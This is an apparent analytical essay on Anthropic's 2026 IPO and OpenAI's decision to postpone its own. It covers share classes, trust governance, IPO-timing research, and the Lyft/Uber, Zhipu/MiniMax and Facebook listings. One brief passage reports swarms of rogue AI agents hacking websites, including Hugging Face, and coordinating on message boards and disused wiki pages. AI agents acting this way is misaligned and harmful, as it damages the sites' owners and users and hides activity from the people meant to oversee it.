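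The share structure therefore matters more than the duty, because it determines who chooses the directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and the cover of Anthropic's S-1 describe five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
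| E | Staff other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |

The Class F share elects the other three directors. It keeps 50.1 per cent of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues, and lasts until fewer than three founders have been left at the company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. A fund that thinks the company is spending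 too much on safety can sell its shares, but it can't replace the board.

The Trust should have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Four were in place at the IPO: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought the four looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

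Staff can also limit what the Trust does. A board committee can refuse the Trust's choice for one designated seat of its four, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the question to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarised a TechCrunch report. If staff backed the committee, the Trust would be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Many of those employees, unlike the trustees, own shares and would lose money if caution hurt the price. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described it in October, but the post presumed that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

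### Quarterly results and the safety mission

Since public shareholders can't outvote the founders, the main worry is the share price. Listed companies usually report results every quarter, and disappointing results can make the shares fall within minutes. The company then raises less from each new share it sells, and the shares it pays staff with are worth less.

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. If it had postponed a model over a safety concern and lost 5 per cent of that revenue, the operating loss would have been about $1.4 billion, or two and a half times as large. This assumes its costs would have stayed the same because it had already promised to pay for the compute. A private company with the same contracts would lose the same amount, but as a listed company, Anthropic's managers would have to explain the loss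 in public a few weeks later, perhaps without being able to describe the danger in detail.

Altman gave safety as one reason for OpenAI to wait. Some of the tension between safety and going public was visible in Anthropic's S-1. Mowshowitz read its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which many safety researchers regard as one of the most dangerous things an AI company could do. He noted the filing's warning that Anthropic would lose to rivals if it failed at this. He also found that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He thought Anthropic understated to investors how much it would give up for safety.

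Anthropic told investors about some costs. It placed 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in a fund for public benefit. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. It also disclosed that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reported that some outside experts suspect much of this is *distillation*, in which someone queries a model an enormous number of times to train another. Anthropic could stop more of it, but its reported growth would be lower.

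Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic arguably passed one such test in February, when it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost federal business. It was still private then, so the episode is good evidence about its founders but weaker evidence about how they will act at a public company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published nine days after the listing, described an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it. A split that bad probably began before the listing.

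### Whether a listed company is easier to hold to account

But a private company can weaken its safety commitments without telling anyone. A listed one has to publish more, and can get into legal trouble if what it publishes is false. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the IPO can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the S-1, and they don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. Its directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they can show that they took reasonable care. If Anthropic had known of a serious failure of its safety controls and left it out of the S-1, the lawsuits could have been very expensive.

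Listing also makes it much easier to sue a company over its mission. Only shareholders can sue to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's balancing duty. At a private company, they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which for Anthropic meant about $19 billion worth at its May valuation. At a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offer price. A small charity or a few wealthy critics could afford that and bring a case, though they would probably lose because the courts give directors so much latitude.

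Securities laws mainly protect investors. Shareholders can claim compensation for a fall in the share price, but a securities lawsuit doesn't compensate people harmed by an AI system. Liability can also make companies' promises vaguer, because lawyers will prefer promises that nobody can prove false. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay pointed out that it was never legally binding.

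Anthropic's voluntary reporting has a similar weakness, because the company chooses the goals and assesses its own progress. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its mission at least every two years. Anthropic goes further by making its report public and planning one every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress towards five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with commentary from the Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Since Anthropic wrote the assessment, the Trust's commentary is the part most worth reading, particularly if the trustees ever disagree with the company.

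A company can accept formal limits without listing, as OpenAI has. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of its non-profit foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that Anthropic must leave such decisions to its board. On paper, then, OpenAI has the clearer check on releases. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to make so little public. Outsiders would learn more about how the committee works from OpenAI's S-1, but they will now have to wait longer for it.

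## What research and earlier rivals show about listing order

IPOs tend to come in waves, in which many companies list within a year or two and few list for some time afterwards. Economists have compared thousands of companies that listed early in a wave with others that listed late. They broadly agree that companies watch one another's IPOs, but not on whether the best companies go first. Very few of their results isolate the effect of listing order itself.

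### Why one successful IPO brings others

Lowry and Schwert found in *IPO Market Cycles* (2002) that more American companies go public after periods when new shares have jumped on their first day. According to an earlier version of the paper, when the average first-day rise was 10 percentage points higher in one month between 1985 and 1997, four or five more companies listed the next month. An average of about 32 companies listed each month.

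This seems odd, because other companies should want to avoid selling their shares so cheaply. Lowry and Schwert explain it by splitting the first-day rise into three parts. One depends on the type of company, since technology shares usually jump more. Another comes from what investors told the underwriters during the roadshow, which the underwriters build only partly into the offer price. The rest comes from news during the first day's trading. Only the roadshow part reliably predicted how many companies would file afterwards. Those companies were responding to news that investors would pay more than expected, and the same news helped cause the first-day rise.

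Anthropic's roadshow produced this kind of news, as its $83 offer price was about 12 per cent above the $74 midpoint of its range. In the 1985–97 data, an increase of that size went with a first-day rise about 11 percentage points larger than usual. Anthropic's shares rose about 17 per cent on their first day, so investors could have predicted much of the rise. However, the small IPOs of that period are only a rough guide to one that raised $81 billion.

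Lowry and Schwert also found that a company neither gained nor lost by filing when other new shares were rising sharply on their first day, because the average rise at that time had no bearing on how cheaply the company later sold its own shares. A first-day rise in Anthropic's shares is therefore not, by itself, a reason for OpenAI to avoid listing.

A high price for the first company's IPO attracts more followers than a low one. *IPO Market Timing* (Altı, 2005) offers an explanation, using a model in which some large investors know whether prospects are good for the whole group of companies. These investors never knowingly overpay, so a high price can only mean good news. Bad news may lead to a low price, but so may low bids from investors who have good news and want to keep it to themselves for later IPOs.

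Suppose good and bad prospects are equally likely, and that investors with good news bid high half the time. A high price then proves that prospects are good. After a low price, prospects still have a one-in-three chance of being good, so less informed investors still fear bidding against people who know more. Companies that don't urgently need money stay private until that fear fades.

If Altı's model is right, a successful first IPO makes the second easier, which is nearly the opposite of the argument that the first company uses up the available money. But the model only partly fits OpenAI and Anthropic. In the model, the companies most likely to need money go first, whereas OpenAI put off its IPO even though it was losing far more than Anthropic.

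### Whether stronger companies list first

Çolak and Günay (2009), in *Strategic Waiting in the IPO Markets*, argue that strong companies often let weaker ones test the market. Their model works roughly like this, with invented numbers:

- Two companies can each list now or later. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and nobody knows which.
- In a good economy, listing is worth 6 to the stronger company and 4 to the weaker one. In a bad economy the IPO fails and costs either company 2.
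- If one company lists now, the other sees the result and can avoid a failure. If neither does, both list later without knowing.
- Waiting takes a fifth off the value of whatever happens later.

Each company's best choice depends on what the other does, so each picks at random with certain odds. Here the weaker company has a 50 per cent chance of listing now, and the stronger one a 25 per cent chance. The stronger company loses more by waiting, so it will wait only if the weaker one is fairly likely to go first. The weaker company lists alone three times as often as the stronger one.

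Çolak and Günay tested the idea on American IPOs from 1970 to 2007. They looked at periods when the number of IPOs was rising and ranked companies by how their shares performed over the following three or five years. The median company in the best tenth listed between 26 and 93 days later than the median in the worst tenth, depending on the measure. Ranking companies by cash flow instead gave a delay of 37 to 48 days.

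The same study found that 68 per cent of the companies that later joined the S&P 500 were not the first in their industry to list during the wave. Microsoft was 18th and Starbucks 15th. This is weaker support than it seems, because the other 32 per cent were first. If ten companies in an industry listed in random order, each would have only a 10 per cent chance of being first. Many industries had fewer than ten IPOs, so the 68 per cent figure means little unless we know how many each had.

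Other researchers have found the reverse. Chemmanur and He (2008), in an earlier version of *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision*, studied 6,647 IPOs and compared the first 25 per cent of companies to list in each industry's wave with the last 25 per cent. Yearly profit as a share of assets was 2.3 percentage points higher for the early companies, when the average was only 5 per cent. In their model, the stronger company gains more from listing because it can put more money to good use. Aghamolla and Guttman (2021), in *Strategic Timing of IPOs and Disclosure*, also predict that strong companies list first while others wait to see how investors react.

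The two sets of results may differ because Çolak and Günay counted IPOs across the whole market, while Chemmanur and He looked for waves within each industry. The industry approach is closer to the situation of two AI companies. Neither result is large enough to be much of a guide to a particular pair of rivals.

Listing early may also cost more. Banerjee, Güçbilmez and Pawlina (2016), in *Leaders and Followers in Hot IPO Markets*, studied 8,160 American IPOs from 1975 to 2012. Shares in companies that listed in the first two quarters of a wave rose by an average of 22.8 per cent on the first day, compared with 12.5 per cent for those that listed later. On an offering the size of Anthropic's, a difference of 10 percentage points is worth about $8 billion.

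They think strong companies accept this cost to prove their quality, because weaker ones can't afford to copy them. Among companies less than four years old, the average first-day rise was 34.8 per cent for those that listed early and 15.6 per cent for those that listed late. For companies over 16 years old, timing made little difference, presumably because investors already knew them well. Anthropic was about five years old, but investors had studied it so closely that it had little need to prove itself by selling shares cheaply.

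### The selection problem

In June, Lee reported that companies that list later than others in their industry generally do worse. Lee also wrote that companies with stronger competitive advantages tend to list first. Those companies would probably do better in any order, so the finding isn't necessarily a reason to hurry.

Suppose strong companies earn 10 per cent a year on their assets, weak ones earn 4 per cent, and the order of listing affects neither. If the strong companies list first, the early group will earn 6 percentage points more than the late group, and someone who saw only the averages might wrongly attribute the difference to going first. If strong companies wait instead, as Çolak and Günay found, the averages will make going first look worse than it is, which could hide a real advantage.

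Chemmanur and He adjusted for industry, date and various features of the companies and their offerings, but they couldn't adjust for things that only a company's managers know, such as how well its next product is going. This problem is worse for one of Banerjee and colleagues' findings, that "leaders" later invested more, grew faster and stayed more profitable than other companies. They defined leaders as companies that listed early *and* had unusually large first-day price rises, so investors had already picked many of them out as promising.

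A good test of whether listing first helps a company needs the order to be decided by something unrelated to the companies' strength. For example, a government shutdown might delay the SEC's review of one company's filing just after the agency had finished reviewing a rival's. Nothing like that decided the order here. Anthropic had grown faster over the year and was close to breaking even, which made it easier to list. If it does better than OpenAI in 2027, those strengths could be the reason, rather than the listing order.

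### Companies that list because a rival did

The best evidence that companies respond to a particular competitor comes from drug development. In *IPO Peer Effects*, Aghamolla and Thakor (2021) followed 2,570 private companies, of which 237 listed between 2001 and 2016. They had records of every drug each company was developing, sorted into 669 disease categories, so they could define direct competitors as companies working on the same disease.

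In an average quarter, a company had a 0.31 per cent chance of listing. If a direct competitor had listed in the past year, the chance rose to 0.44 per cent, an increase of about 40 per cent. The effect was strongest where many companies were working on the same disease, and weaker when the newly listed competitor was far ahead.

Two competitors might also list in the same year because of a breakthrough that helps both. To account for this, Aghamolla and Thakor looked at competitors of competitors. Suppose company A competes with B, and B competes with C, but A and C work on unrelated diseases. If C lists, B becomes more likely to list, and A may then follow B. A breakthrough in A's field probably wouldn't explain that sequence, because C doesn't work in that field. They still found the effect when they measured it this way.

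OpenAI and Anthropic are closely matched and compete mainly through research, so they resemble the drug companies that reacted most. This makes it more believable that OpenAI's executives worried about Anthropic listing first, but it does not show that they were right to worry. Even after a 40 per cent increase, the probability of listing was still tiny, and most of the drug companies whose competitors listed stayed private.

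Companies that listed within a year after a direct competitor raised about as much money as other newly listed companies and sold their shares at about the same discount. Their profits, sales and research spending over the next year were not significantly different either. Any serious damage from listing second should have shown up at least partly in these figures. However, a small disadvantage might not be detectable in a sample of 237 IPOs, and drug companies raise far less money than AI companies do.

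The followers also did not benefit noticeably from the lessons that a first IPO is supposed to provide. They took about as long as other companies to get from filing to listing. Companies that followed a competitor onto the market later developed more drugs than those that stayed private, but some of that difference may again be due to selection, because a company with more drugs to develop has more reason to list.

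### Lyft and Uber

Individual cases can't separate luck from strategy, but they do show what happened to both rivals. These are the companies discussed below:

| Company | First day of trading | Offer price | First-day close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 18 May 2012 | $38 | $38.23 | +0.6% |
| Lyft | 29 March 2019 | $72 | $78.29 | +8.7% |
| Uber | 10 May 2019 | $45 | $41.57 | −7.6% |
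| Zhipu | 8 January 2026 | HK$116.20 | HK$131.50 | +13% |
| MiniMax | 9 January 2026 | HK$165 | HK$345 | +109% |

Lyft and Uber were both ride-hailing companies losing a lot of money, and Uber was several times larger. Aghamolla and Thakor noted that Uber reportedly sped up its IPO after learning that Lyft would soon list. Lyft still listed six weeks before Uber.

Lyft's shares fell below their offer price on the second day of trading. By the evening Uber set its own price, they were almost a quarter below the offer price, at about $55. Uber had told investors to expect a price between $44 and $50, and settled on $45. That valued it at about $82 billion, although banks had talked the year before of as much as $120 billion. Uber's losses and slowing growth explain part of the gap, and a trade dispute between the United States and China was pulling share prices down that week. But Lyft was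 the most similar company on the market, and its fall probably lowered Uber's valuation too.

A column on The Lowdown Blog (2026) argued that waiting could especially hurt Anthropic, as the better-run company, because a poor reception for OpenAI might force Anthropic to delay or shrink its IPO. Uber accepted a lower price but did not delay, which supports a milder version of this argument. The risk also disappears if the first IPO goes well, as Anthropic's did.

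Lyft's offer price valued it at about 11 times its 2018 revenue, compared with about 7 times for Uber. Going first may have helped Lyft, but its faster growth is enough to explain much of the difference. Its revenue doubled in 2018, while Uber's grew by roughly 40 per cent.

A year after its IPO, Lyft traded at about $27, more than 60 per cent below its offer price. Uber traded at about $33 a year after its own IPO, a little over a quarter below its offer price. Lyft was already doing worse in February 2020, before the pandemic emptied the streets, when its shares were about a third below their offer price and Uber's about a tenth. At the end of 2024, Uber was worth more than twenty times as much as Lyft, up from between three and four times as much at their IPOs.

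Listing first did not give Lyft a lasting lead. Uber's delivery business and its operations in dozens of countries mattered far more than Lyft's six-week head start. The case is less informative about competition for investors' money, because the two companies together raised only about $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic are also much closer in size than Uber and Lyft were.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

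Zhipu and MiniMax are closer to OpenAI and Anthropic in that both develop large AI models. They listed in Hong Kong a day apart, and MiniMax, which went second, had a much better first day. MiniMax had set its offer price before Zhipu's shares began to trade, so Zhipu's trading couldn't have influenced that price. A one-day gap is too short to test whether the order mattered. The two listings are more useful as examples of what can happen to the share prices of the first pure-play model developers on a market.

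Zhipu's shares reached HK$1,993 on 29 May, 17 times their offer price, according to 财新网's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026). The company was then worth over HK$880 billion, or about $113 billion. Shares in both Zhipu and MiniMax nearly halved in the next two weeks. The two companies joined the Hang Seng Tech index on 8 June, during that fall, so buying by index funds was not enough to stop it.

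Early shareholders would soon be free to sell, which gave investors another reason to be nervous. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, reported that a record wave of lock-up expiries was starting in Hong Kong, with $11.5 billion of shares about to reach the market. But when the restrictions ended in early July, both companies' shares rose. Zhipu's were up about 15 per cent on 9 July, the day after its restrictions ended, according to 财联社's *MINIMAX解禁首日港股AI双雄仍延续强势 智谱一度涨超20%* (2026). Investors had known the date for months, and some had probably sold in June to get ahead of it.

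Zhipu used the high price to seek more money. *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reported that it wanted HK$31.4 billion from a new share sale, about seven times what its IPO had raised six months before. This is good evidence that a listing can make later fundraising quick. The amount raised can also depend heavily on the month of the sale. On 24 November the shares were at HK$329.40, according to 钛媒体's *港股大模型股高开低走，智谱震幅近20%*, so selling the same number then would have brought in a fraction of the money.

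Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax has been listed for a full year. In late November, Zhipu's shares were worth nearly three times their offer price, but 83 per cent less than at their peak. Prices were still unstable in December. MiniMax rose 48 per cent and Zhipu 20 per cent during trading on 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026).

Anthropic's shares will probably swing less than Zhipu's, because Anthropic is more than ten times as large as Zhipu was at its peak and many more institutions follow it. But if OpenAI's share price depends partly on Anthropic's, the month OpenAI lists could easily matter more than the fact that it lists second.

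### Facebook's first year

Facebook listed a year after LinkedIn, another social network, but it was by far the largest. Its IPO raised $16 billion and valued it at $104 billion. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it was making a steady profit, and hardly any company was better known.

Facebook's shares nevertheless lost about half their value within three months. Lee attributes this to worries about mobile advertising. People were moving from computers to phones, and Facebook had not yet shown that it could sell many advertisements there. A year after the IPO the shares were at about $26, 31 per cent below the offer price of $38. They returned to that price only in August 2013, after mobile advertising had started to bring in substantial revenue.

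Thousands of investors had studied Facebook's accounts, yet either those who bought at $38 or those who sold at $19 badly misjudged the company. Investors could misjudge Anthropic just as badly, since nobody knows what customers will pay for AI models in five years. A rival listing in September 2012 would have had to sell its shares while Facebook's looked like a failure. Twitter waited until November 2013, after Facebook had recovered, and Twitter's shares rose 73 per cent on their first day. The long gap helped Twitter, though the company never became nearly as valuable as Facebook.

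A good company's shares do not always recover. People remember Facebook's first year partly because its shares later did. Groupon, which sold discount vouchers online, listed at $20 a share in November 2011. Its shares also lost most of their value within a year, and they never regained it. In the autumn of 2012, an investor could not have known from the two share prices alone which company the market had misjudged.

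## Why OpenAI postponed and Anthropic went ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic also had to choose their dates without knowing how investors would treat them. As late as May 2026, many advisers expected OpenAI to take the first formal step. OpenAI had told some investors that it could list as early as September, according to ARY News' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters feature. That was sooner than the fourth-quarter date in the January report.

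OpenAI's leaders disagreed about the date, however. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, an analyst's note for PitchBook, traces the disagreement to October 2025, when the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was already telling associates that she favoured 2027. By spring she was arguing that OpenAI needed more time because of its spending commitments and the burden of reporting to public shareholders. Altman wanted to list in September. So Friar probably opposed the hurry to list when the Journal described it.

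Musk's lawsuit ended in OpenAI's favour in mid-May, which removed one of the obstacles the Journal had named. But that spring the Journal also reported, as Axios noted, that OpenAI had missed its internal revenue targets.

Executives at each company pressed the banks for information about the other's plans, and some banks working for both had to separate their teams to prevent leaks. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales inflated its revenue. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought that whichever company listed first could make its own method the standard. OpenAI therefore had a reason to list first beyond wanting to win the race.

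### Two draft filings in a week

On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had submitted its draft S-1 that day. A week later, OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) said only that the company had submitted its draft "recently", so the order of the two submissions is unproven. Rolfes dates OpenAI's draft to 8 June, but that is only the day OpenAI announced it. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, wrote more carefully that Anthropic had "seemingly" won.

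The Standard's *Anthropic moves toward IPO stepping up race with OpenAI* cites a Reuters report from May that OpenAI would file in the coming weeks. After Anthropic's announcement, Herald Business wrote that OpenAI did not appear to have filed yet. So Anthropic very probably submitted first, although OpenAI could have quietly submitted its draft a few days earlier. The order of the drafts made little practical difference, but OpenAI learned from the announcement that its rival was serious. Reports soon pointed to an October debut for Anthropic.

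OpenAI warned that its own listing "may be a while", but didn't say what it thought would be easier to do as a private company. Rolfes saw the announcement as a compromise in which Altman got his filing and Friar avoided a deadline. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have just been cautious, since a company that misses an announced date looks weak.

The wording also fit almost any date. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI could list by autumn. 杨宸's *万亿美元估值撞上SpaceX大跌* notes that, within days, other reports said Altman expected an IPO within a year. In late June, however, OpenAI had still not held any pre-IPO meetings with investors, according to a CNBC report cited in Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026). A company that firmly intended to list in September would probably have started them.

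### The $1 trillion condition

On 25 June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Quartz (2026), advisers had told Altman that OpenAI could wait until 2027 and list at a valuation of $1 trillion, or list sooner at a lower one. Altman told them he would not accept less than $1 trillion.

The advisers feared that individual investors would be less keen on OpenAI because SpaceX's shares had dropped to $153 from a closing peak of $202 the week before. Investors who had bought at the peak had lost about a quarter of their money, though those who had bought in the IPO at $135 were still 13 per cent ahead.

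OpenAI had other reasons for caution in its own business. *科技股拖累大盘，OpenAI或将IPO推迟至2027年* (杨亮, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had been stuck at around 900 million users, surprising investors who had expected it to pass a billion easily. OpenAI had also made a net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion.

Altman's target of $1 trillion was 17 per cent above OpenAI's $852 billion valuation after its last private round. Quartz made the increase look larger by comparing the target with $730 billion, the company's valuation before it received the new money from that round.

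OpenAI's $1 trillion target was still hard to defend in June. Its annualized revenue was about $25 billion, so the target was 40 times revenue, while private investors had just valued Anthropic at about 21 times revenue. By the third quarter, OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $40 billion, and the same valuation was only 25 times revenue. Anthropic's IPO investors paid 22 times revenue. Waiting a few months brought OpenAI much closer to a price it could justify, although nobody could be sure in June that it would.

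Rolfes thought OpenAI also wanted to avoid an awkward comparison. A prospectus published in autumn would have shown OpenAI's full-year loss for 2025 just as Anthropic was reporting its first operating profit. One published in 2027 would lead with the accounts for 2026. OpenAI's revenue had grown faster than its losses. Counting share-based pay, it lost about $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026. The 2026 accounts may still not look much better at first glance, because operating losses in the second and third quarters alone came to about $21 billion even without share-based pay, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025.

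OpenAI's plans for computing power had changed too. By February, the $1.4 trillion of commitments it described in 2025 had become about $600 billion of spending through 2030. Rolfes suggested that a delay would give the new figure time to settle before the SEC and short sellers (investors who bet on falling prices) examined it. This is speculation, but OpenAI would have had to explain in a prospectus exactly what it owed and when.

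The Times relied on unnamed sources, as the Journal had in January. Bloomberg reported the next day that OpenAI might list in 2027, after Anthropic. Altman later confirmed the delay, which supports the Times's reporting on the date but doesn't prove that its sources were right about the reasons.

Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell by as much as 13 per cent after the report, because its investors had been counting on an early listing. SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI and had a $40 billion loan to repay in March 2027.

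### Altman's explanation in September

In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, published the next day, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety". Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman wanted to work out what safety and alignment would require and how companies and governments could cooperate on them. Altman also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list.

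People were unusually worried about AI that week. Swarms of rogue AI agents had hacked websites, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, and had communicated with one another on message boards and disused wiki pages. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, and he suggested to Fortune that the leading developers might soon announce a pact to slow down together.

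He connected the delay with OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a non-profit foundation oversees the business. He said OpenAI had put up with this complicated arrangement so that it could make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. But the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and an IPO would not automatically take that power away. If staying private makes OpenAI safer, it probably does so in less formal ways, by sparing managers the pressure of quarterly results and the time they would spend selling shares.

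### Price or safety

The timing suggests that price was the original reason. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 eleven weeks before the interview, and the Times's sources talked about markets, losses and the valuation. Friar had objected even earlier, over money and readiness. An executive who fears that investors won't pay enough also has a good reason to give a different explanation in public, because admitting that fear would make the next sale harder.

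The safety explanation fits the September decision better. In June OpenAI was only leaning towards a delay and could still have listed in 2026 if markets improved. In September Altman gave up that option. His remarks to staff about slowing development also fit his explanation. Slowing down would reduce OpenAI's revenue, but the company was only considering it, so the remarks are weaker evidence than an actual slowdown would be.

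OpenAI's fundraising that autumn is some evidence that price was no longer the only obstacle to listing. It sought private money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and got some at $1.25 trillion, both well above Altman's target of $1 trillion. If he had been waiting only for that valuation, he had some reason to reconsider the delay. However, an investment of up to $20 billion by a few private investors doesn't show what the public would pay for a much larger offering, and markets were still unsettled. By November it was also too late to prepare a listing for 2026.

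Both explanations can be true. Altman may have wanted to list only if OpenAI could get a $1 trillion valuation and spare the attention, in which case either problem alone was enough to stop him. Frightening incidents also make new regulation and lawsuits more likely, which should lower the price investors will pay, and OpenAI would have had to describe those risks in its prospectus. OpenAI probably moved the IPO to 2027 because of price, and the alarm over safety gave Altman a further reason to keep that date.

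OpenAI could afford to wait because it had raised enough money privately. According to the projections in Rolfes's note, it expected to use about $27 billion of cash in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027. The $122 billion March round alone could cover both years, not counting capital spending and other investments. OpenAI also planned to let employees sell shares at the $852 billion valuation, according to The Next Web (2026), so they had less reason to push for an IPO.

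Rolfes gave a different impression in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, saying OpenAI was "under capital pressure today" and needed the public markets. His own figures suggest the pressure would come later. He expected OpenAI to need about $110 billion in 2028, including investment in computing, which is a lot to raise from private investors in one year.

OpenAI's easy access to private money weakens the delay as evidence of Altman's commitment to safety. Postponing would have been a real sacrifice if the company had badly needed the money from an IPO, but it could get by without one for at least another year. This access doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI needed private money to wait for either reason.

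### Why Anthropic went ahead

Anthropic had much less reason to wait for a better price. Investors valued it at $183 billion in December 2025, $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion. Its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by then. In December, Amodei had said that Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in revenue within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome. Garfinkle reported that buyers were competing fiercely for existing Anthropic shares in private sales, while OpenAI's were said to be less in demand.

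Anthropic also had better accounts to show. In summer, it was telling investors to expect an operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter, although that figure left out share-based pay and benefited from a temporary discount on computing power from SpaceX. Growth then slowed in the third quarter. If Anthropic had waited until 2027, it might have had to show investors several slower quarters in a row, so it had a reason to list while its yearly growth still looked very high.

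OpenAI's delay gave Anthropic the chance to list first. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, told Morningstar that the first company to list "gets to define 'the playing field'", including which measures count as success. Rolfes warned that although Anthropic would have no OpenAI share price to limit its own, investors would treat its first weeks of trading as a verdict on the whole industry. He thought Anthropic should ignore OpenAI's plans and choose its date according to how well Claude was doing and whether it had settled its dispute with the government, which was still unresolved when Anthropic listed.

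Amodei's position on safety made Anthropic's decision to go ahead awkward. On 12 September, the day Fortune released Altman's interview, Amodei published a post saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. He promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside Anthropic. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, wrote that Altman had left the next move to Amodei. Six weeks later, Anthropic published its S-1.

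Listing did not strictly contradict Anthropic's position that it would slow down if the rest of the industry did too. A company with this position still needs chips and staff while it waits for an agreement, and its founders can use their voting control to honour one after the listing. It also needs enough influence for other companies to care whether it signs. The argument's weakness is that every developer can use it. An IPO that raises tens of billions of dollars, largely for computing power, also makes it easier to build more capable models if there is no agreement.

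In 2022, Anthropic's founders kept Claude from the public because they feared starting a race. *The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that they told investors they were prepared to make the same decision again. Reuters reported that when Altman heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot, he ordered staff to speed up a competing product, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. By holding back, Anthropic lost the lead and didn't prevent the race, which is a good argument for slowing down together. But the founders' promise was about what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model, and didn't explain why the company should list that autumn, when it had enough cash to wait.

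### How much OpenAI valued being first

When Altman rejected a lower price in June, he knew that Anthropic had submitted a draft and might list in October. OpenAI could still have tried to list in September. His choice therefore puts a rough upper limit on how much he valued being first.

To raise $60 billion, OpenAI would have to sell about 7 per cent of itself at a valuation of $852 billion, or 6 per cent at $1 trillion. The difference of 1 per cent is worth about $10 billion at the higher valuation. If Altman cared only about money, $10 billion is therefore the upper limit on what he thought it was worth to be first and have the cash a year sooner. If OpenAI could have got a valuation of only $600 billion in 2026, it would have had to sell 10 per cent, and the limit rises to $40 billion. Nobody has reported what valuation the advisers thought possible. Altman may also have wanted the $1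 trillion valuation for its own sake, which would raise the limit further.

Even $40 billion is only 4 per cent of a trillion-dollar company, which is hard to reconcile with the more dramatic claims people made in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described a fundraising contest that would decide which company secured more computing power. Luria told Reuters that both companies were racing to list before they ran out of capital. If Altman had believed either claim, it would have been reckless of him to haggle over the last 15 per cent of the price.

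He may still have thought that a successful first listing was very valuable, but doubted that OpenAI could manage one. If its shares had sold badly in September, OpenAI would have set a low benchmark for itself and one that Anthropic could easily beat a month later. The postponement is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's confidence in its own IPO than about the value of going first in general.

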